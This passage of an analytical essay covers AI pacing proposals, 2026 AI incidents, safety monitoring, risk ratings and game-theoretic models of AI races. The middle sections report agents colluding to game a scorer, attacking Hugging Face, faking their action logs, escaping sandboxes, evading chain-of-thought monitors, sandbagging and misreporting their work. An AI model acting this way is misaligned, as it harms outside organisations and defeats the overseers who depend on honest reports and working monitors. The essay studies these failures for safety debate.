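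Waiting would not by itself keep people involved either. After the 90 days, a sufficiently capable model could still build its successor alone unless regulators used their power to block training or internal use. The wait would give them time to study the model before deciding, but that would help little if they couldn't tell whether it was dangerous.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI suggested a different way to slow development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that all developers track how well their models predict text and use the result to set limits that none would cross until safety methods had improved.

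A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain it is about text that it hasn't seen before. To calculate it, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

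Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability given to each correct one. If a model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and another a probability of 1/4, its log-perplexity would be about 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.83, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the scores at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear. The percentages below are those scores converted to the geometric average probability assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

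| Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last range, but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is his main reason for using a general measure. A regulator can test for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons, but not for an ability that nobody has foreseen. He also thinks that "as soon as 2027" AI could produce so many advances in pretraining, so quickly, that monitoring couldn't keep up.

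Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. They might, for example, have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They would set later limits the same way. But he set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. The unpredictability that makes a general measure attractive also makes a limit hard to set, because nobody knows which score is the last safe one.

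### Whether perplexity can limit progress

Aguirre wants limits on computing power, which regulators would have to keep lowering as training methods improved. A limit on perplexity would avoid this problem, because a model trained with better methods gets a better perplexity score and so would reach the limit sooner.

Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges in using perplexity as a measure. Companies use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, so as models approach it, small changes in the score may come with large gains in ability.

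Models are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a word, and each has a total loss of 1.0 for it. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.5. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic sooner than an equally capable OpenAI model. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

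A more serious problem is that a perplexity limit would miss improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

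Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this effect using models whose weights anyone can download. Scores on an index that combines many tests rose 52% as fast for models at a fixed perplexity as for the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into the other methods.

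Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, and its poor score would hide its ability. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, but less than other pacing proposals, and would use it only alongside other measures. That seems right, and regulators would also have to test directly what the finished model can do.

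### Limits relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that society should restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, because people might no longer understand its decisions well enough to challenge them.

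Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise over time. In a post accompanying the essay, Altman said this should happen as confidence in safety grows and people's own abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The conditions for the first threshold would concern how well people can monitor the models. The essay also says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control.

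OpenAI's concern goes beyond alignment. Amodei would respond to a dangerous model with better safety work, which would allow development to continue, but OpenAI holds that some models might be too capable even if the safety work succeeded. Aguirre makes a similar point with his example of a fern, which couldn't run General Motors even if everyone obeyed it.

Altman and Brockman don't specify the permitted gap or how to measure it. They suggest perplexity, together with other tests, as the best basis for thresholds, but a score for predicting text doesn't show how far a system has exceeded human understanding. An AI can be far better than people at chess without threatening human control. A useful limit would have to concern abilities that affect control, such as planning, persuasion and hacking, and somebody would have to decide how to combine them.

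### Whether pacing only postpones the danger

Mowshowitz objects that a company that paces itself is still heading for superintelligence. He argues that Anthropic races towards it in order to lead a "race to the top" on standards, and so encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on standards. He considers the standards at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei merely asserts that careful work will make the risks of later systems very small.

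Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible doesn't fully answer this. Safe AI might be possible, but only after 20 years of research. In that case, his condition for stopping wouldn't be met, and a delay of a year or two wouldn't be enough.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this objection for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. If he is right, pacing on Amodei's scale would mostly delay the disaster. But if each extra year of research removes a large part of the risk, the same delay could make a big difference.

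### Who sets the speed

Another complaint is that AI companies shouldn't decide how fast AI develops. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a company's voluntary pause ends when that company decides it is satisfied. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the pause, and outsiders can't check either decision.

Amodei agrees that voluntary measures aren't enough, and his proposed law would give regulators the final decisions. But he and OpenAI are also suggesting what those regulators should measure, and both focus on safety. A public more worried about jobs or concentrated power might want AI to develop more slowly than any safety test required. Amodei says that society must have a voice and that pacing would allow more time for public debate. Neither he nor OpenAI has explained how the outcome of that debate would change the permitted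 speed.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears the regulators. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

Exempting smaller companies partly answers him, but a newcomer would lose the exemption on reaching the frontier, just when it became a serious competitor. Audits and embedded evaluators would cost it a larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI. The waiting period would instead put incumbents at a disadvantage, because it would slow down the companies that advance the frontier while those behind them could keep catching up. Whether the law protected incumbents would therefore depend on which parts Congress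 adopted and how much influence the companies had over the details.

### Slowing down while keeping a lead

Amodei wants democracies both to slow down and to stay ahead of China, and this is the hardest conflict for him to resolve. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the United States alone took the extra year or two he hopes for, it could lose its whole lead.

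He answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. He wants stronger controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. These would allow a delay of a year or two only if they worked much better than existing controls have. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would also have less to copy, so China might catch up more slowly than one would expect from subtracting the delay from the American lead.

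Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

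## Whether present methods could make AGI safe enough

Lifland and Amodei both want AI research to slow down, but they disagree about how much safer an extra year or two would make AI. Much the same question divides people who want to stop from people who want to build. The argument against building AGI depends on the risk being high and staying high despite several years of effort. A careful developer can accept that the risk is high today, as long as that effort can make it small in the time available.

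Suppose building AGI with today's methods carries a 30% risk of catastrophe (the numbers here are invented). If research and care halve the risk every year, it falls to 7.5% after two years. If they remove only a twentieth of it each year, it is still about 27%. Some of the risk may also come from faults that stay hidden until a system is powerful enough to act on them. Ordinary testing can't reduce that part, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns faults that people could see. If hidden faults account for 15 of the 30 points, and research and care halve the rest every year, the total is about 19% after two years and never falls below 15%.

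### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented failure. OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

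According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They worked together to trick the program that scored them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Investigators found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small in scale.

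This resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Training rewarded the agents for high scores, and they pursued those scores in ways their developer didn't want. But they were trying to pass a test, which is very different from planning to take over the world. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the tampering targeted the automated scorer.

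The investigation covered little more than the week of the attack. It excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, their continued breach of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

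Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calling the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last one we get. Someone in favor of building AGI could reply that engineers learn from warning shots. The strength of that reply depends on how well they fix the problems, and it assumes that the next failure will also be small enough to survive.

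### Other intrusions in 2026

Other companies have had this problem too. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it reported a further incident on 9 September. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several more cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around restrictions on data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

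These cases show that the behaviour occurs across the industry, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of tasks on which models behaved properly. Companies have also been looking harder for it since July, so a rise in reported incidents needn't mean that models are getting worse.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers have relied heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring to catch bad behaviour early, but OpenAI found in September that the method was becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose,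 it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors.

OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded the monitors mainly when instructed to, and found no sign that it hides coded messages in ordinary text. Still, a model might receive fewer flags because it misbehaves less or because it reveals less, so a drop in flags alone can't show how much its behavior has improved.

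The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the model evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning. Models can gain more control over their written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards for their results, or through training on text that other models produced. The researchers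 call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This is some of the best evidence for abstaining, because reading a model's reasoning is an important safeguard, and it is getting weaker as models become more dangerous. Even a careful company can't easily avoid the problem, since the changes that weaken the safeguard also make models more useful. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Competition could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

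Developers can also watch what a model does and look for suspicious patterns in its internal activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI now combines both methods with reading the model's reasoning. When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That test was easier than a real one, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and recorded agents can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

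### Automated alignment research

If AI systems could do alignment research, safety work might keep up with progress in capabilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed ways to train it out of a small model. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

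The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model's score from 40% to 85% would close 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and their overall result was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on each test. If they closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, they would get 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. The researchers hid the test questions from the agents and kept one further test secret. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

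Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, these methods also improved behaviour on the secret test and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six proposals from experienced human researchers closed an average of 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, and that the agents' figure is inflated because it was the best of about 150 attempts.

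They also tried a harder task, in which a weaker model had to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, taken before most of its usual alignment training. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, so the result is little evidence of whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

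The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later, narrower title is more accurate. The study shows that AI can quickly reduce faults that people have already identified and can measure. This supports Amodei's hope that a year of research could achieve a lot, at least for such faults. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also warn that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked independently for days, which would make them slow to study, so alignment could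 improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic regularly rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models. During 2026 the rating got worse:

| Date | Model or document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Very low |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low for Claude Fable 5, with no new concerns about Opus 5 |
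| 14 August | Risk report | Low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. So Anthropic had been too confident by its later standards, and it changed its mind only after real intrusions.

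In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the August rating by arguing that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It also expects its safeguards to prevent most of the remaining harm. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that abilities could change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

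The claim about covert abilities would probably not hold for AGI, because a system that matched skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work would presumably also be good at acting covertly. Anthropic would then have to rely on the other claims. An abstainer can therefore accept that today's models pose a low risk and still expect AGI to be disastrous.

Outsiders have checked some of this work. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the company's method but agrees that the risk is low. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design also tested the November model before its release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz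 tentatively agrees with the "low" rating for that model but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

The November model, Mythos 5.2, broke out of its test environment much less often than its predecessors from a few months earlier. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment, where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 and its twin, Fable 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

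Mowshowitz argued in May that alignment techniques were improving but capabilities were improving faster, so the risk was rising (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*). A model that breaks the rules a tenth as often may still be more dangerous if it can do a hundred times as much damage each time.

### Expert estimates

Anthropic's ratings aren't forecasts about AGI. The best-known survey on that subject is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in autumn 2023 and published in January 2024. They received replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, about 15% of those they contacted. They gave different groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

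| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause this? | 5% | 16.2% |
| How likely is it that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause this? | 10% | 19.4% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause this within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. The groups contained different people, but the result suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate, and that a difference of a few percentage points means little. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

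The Forecasting Research Institute got lower answers in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups had months to discuss their reasons but didn't converge. When the institute asked whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

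Some of the variation comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. Permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe in Grace's survey but not as extinction in the tournament, and a deadline of 2100 excludes later disasters. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety and perhaps to answer surveys about it. Superforecasters have better records, but on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. Both surveys also came before AI agents had attacked real companies.

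Estimates also combine how dangerous the technology is with how well people will handle it. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is consistent with believing that the right choices would make the risk very small, if he doubts that people will make them.

The surveys give little support to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. But a 5% chance may still be enough for the weaker case for abstention, which doesn't require near-certainty.

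### Whether care is enough

Amodei thinks that careful work can make AI's risks very small, though never zero, partly because well-built AI can help defend against AI built carelessly or maliciously. Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of care is enough while developers can't tell what goals a system has. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic can probably manage the problem if it mainly calls for operational excellence, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problem goes well beyond that.

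The intrusions support both views. Anthropic told Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later, rightly, backed away from the claim. A badly configured test explains how a model could reach an outside company, but not why it attacked that company once it could. Better engineering can fix the configuration, but whether developers can prevent the attacking behavior depends on alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

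OpenAI uses several layers of protection. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It has also paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time for safety work.

Layered safeguards work very well if they fail independently. If a model's training, isolation and monitoring each fail once in 20 dangerous situations, all three will fail together only once in 8,000. But a capable model may look for a way past all of them at once. If it finds one in 1 of every 50 situations, the combined failure rate is at least 1 in 50, however good each layer looks on its own. Amodei's argument is strong for accidents and for models that aren't trying to evade their safeguards, but much weaker for models that are. The results on monitoring suggest that models are getting better at evasion.

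Care is also hard to maintain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it, as a responsible company should. But if a company that presents itself as unusually careful can leave an important safeguard off for 11 months, a plan for AGI shouldn't depend on nobody making such a mistake.

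### Evidence that would change minds

More incidents like those seen so far probably won't persuade Amodei that safe AI is impossible, because developers can usually find the cause and fix it. He hasn't said what would persuade him to stop. A serious fault that returned in each new generation of models, despite years of training against it, would be a good reason to stop. So would the loss of chain-of-thought monitoring with nothing to replace it.

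To be persuaded, Yudkowsky and Soares would need evidence that developers can find out a system's goals without relying on its behaviour, and that the method keeps working as systems become more capable. More good behaviour from weak systems won't persuade them.

Experiments in which one team trains a model with a hidden fault and a team of auditors, not told what the fault is, tries to find it could change minds on both sides. Anthropic draws on its experience with adversarially designed training, but concludes from this only that unnoticed, severe misalignment throughout a model is "somewhat unlikely". If auditors reliably found such faults in every new generation, including in models that could detect they were being tested, abstainers would have much less reason to expect a fatal flaw to stay hidden. If auditors kept missing them, Amodei would have little reason to think that another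 year or two of research would be enough. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so repeated failure would be stronger evidence than success.

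## Whether rational rivals would race

Anyone who builds AGI because "someone will build it anyway" is predicting what other people will do. Economists and philosophers have examined that prediction with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They assign each rival a payoff for every combination of choices and look for an equilibrium, where no rival could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be terrible for everyone. These models can't predict what a company or government will do, but they help show what a rival must believe about the prize and the danger for racing to be in its interest.

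### Less safety, more speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

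A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous if it does. With n teams, these effects balance when each team chooses

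s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Having more rivals leads to less safety because a team that wins only one time in five rarely suffers from its own recklessness, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

If every team can see every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. A leader that is ahead by Δ chooses safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that can't tell how close the race is don't react this way to a close rival, and the outcome is safer overall.

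The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams or more information can sometimes make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if enmity is low and risk-taking matters much more than skill.

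In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests within days of release, which puts them nearer the last column, although they can still hide what they haven't released.

Every team in this model must race to build AI and can choose only how careful to be. The results therefore support the fear that a race makes AI more dangerous, but we can't infer from them whether a rival would want to race.

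### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closer to that question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

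They find that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe affects firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

A simplified version of this reasoning needs only three quantities. Let p be the chance that AGI causes doom, V the value of the prize, and L each firm's loss from doom. Then for any firm:

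value of reaching AGI first = (1 − p)V − pL

value if a rival reaches it first = −pL

Reaching AGI first has a negative value once the risk of doom, p, exceeds V/(V + L), where V is the value of the prize and L is each firm's loss from doom. But being first is always worth (1 − p)V more than letting a rival be first. Suppose that V is 10, L is 20, and each firm in the race adds 10 percentage points to the risk. With three firms, the risk is 30% and reaching AGI first is worth 1. With four, the risk is 40% and reaching AGI first is worth −2. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI, but a rival's success would be worth −8, so each would rather be first than let a rival win.

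Dziuda's "may as well" argument fails, however, if one firm's departure makes everyone much safer. In the example, a firm that stays has a one in four chance of winning and an expected value of −6.5. If it quits, the risk from the three remaining firms is 30%, which gives the firm that left an expected value of −6. Quitting is therefore slightly better, even though the others continue.

The critical number also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes doom less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a market with two developers, who would have less to spend on safety. Mergers can also reduce the risk, though they would worry people who fear concentrated power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm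 can gain by committing to slower, safer work if its rivals believe it, because the rivals then slow down too. The researchers think this helps explain why some executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI.

### How the number of rivals matters

The claim that more rivals mean more danger depends on what safety costs. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier studied a contest in which restraint costs nothing directly but makes a player's technology weaker. Player i's expected payoff is

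U = [1 − F(x_max)] × [x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α)] × π_i − F(x_max)

Here x_i is how freely player i lets its technology act, x_max is the highest level any player chooses, and F is the chance that this level causes a catastrophe. Player i's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if it loses safely, and π_i if it wins. A higher α makes a small technological advantage more likely to decide the contest.

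Since only the most reckless player's choice affects the danger, a more cautious player can relax its restrictions and improve its chances of winning without adding risk. All players therefore end up equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on the player who most wants to win. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no single player can make the world safer while the others stay reckless.

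Competitive pressure can outweigh even a great fear of catastrophe. Suppose that two players consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good. They have reason to keep loosening their restrictions until loosening them by another 1% would cut the chance of survival by about 0.02% if α is 1, or by about 1.2% if α is 50.

Polborn finds that two rivals are more dangerous than five, at least when nobody values winning too highly. With many players, a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. The Chicago model has the opposite result because safety uses resources that its firms could otherwise put into speed. That assumption seems closer to the position of AI companies, whose safety researchers need computing power and time. But a contest between two rivals, such as the United States and China, can be very dangerous in either model.

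Competition can even slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting makes sense only for a firm that could survive a rival's mistake and still make money by coming second. Both conditions are plausible for ordinary AI products but much less so for AGI, if the winner gains a decisive advantage.

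### A worked example with two countries

Suppose that two countries must each decide whether to pause or race, and that if both pause, both get 0. If only one races, it gets AGI, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 30%. Without a disaster, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −6. A disaster costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

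- both race: 0.7 × (10 − 6)/2 − 0.3D, or 1.4 − 0.3D each
- one races alone: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2D, or 8 − 0.2D
- one pauses while the other races: 0.8 × (−6) − 0.2D, or −4.8 − 0.2D

The table gives one country's payoffs for three values of D. The game is the same for the other country.

| | D = 10 | D = 45 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 6 | −1 | −12 |
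| It pauses, its rival races | −6.8 | −13.8 | −24.8 |
| Both race | −1.6 | −12.1 | −28.6 |
| Best reply to a rival that pauses | Race | Pause | Pause |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Pause |

At D = 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get −1.6, although both would get 0 if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At D = 45, each country does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. Both countries prefer the one where they pause. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. At D = 100, each country should pause even if its rival races, because joining in would add 10 percentage points to the risk of a disaster this severe.

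When D is above 40, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses, and when D is above 62, it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between those values, the better choice depends on how likely the country thinks its rival is to pause. At D = 45, it should pause only if it thinks the chance is at least 63%. At D = 60, a 5% chance is enough, because racing alone is much worse than pausing together, and joining a race is barely better than pausing while the rival races.

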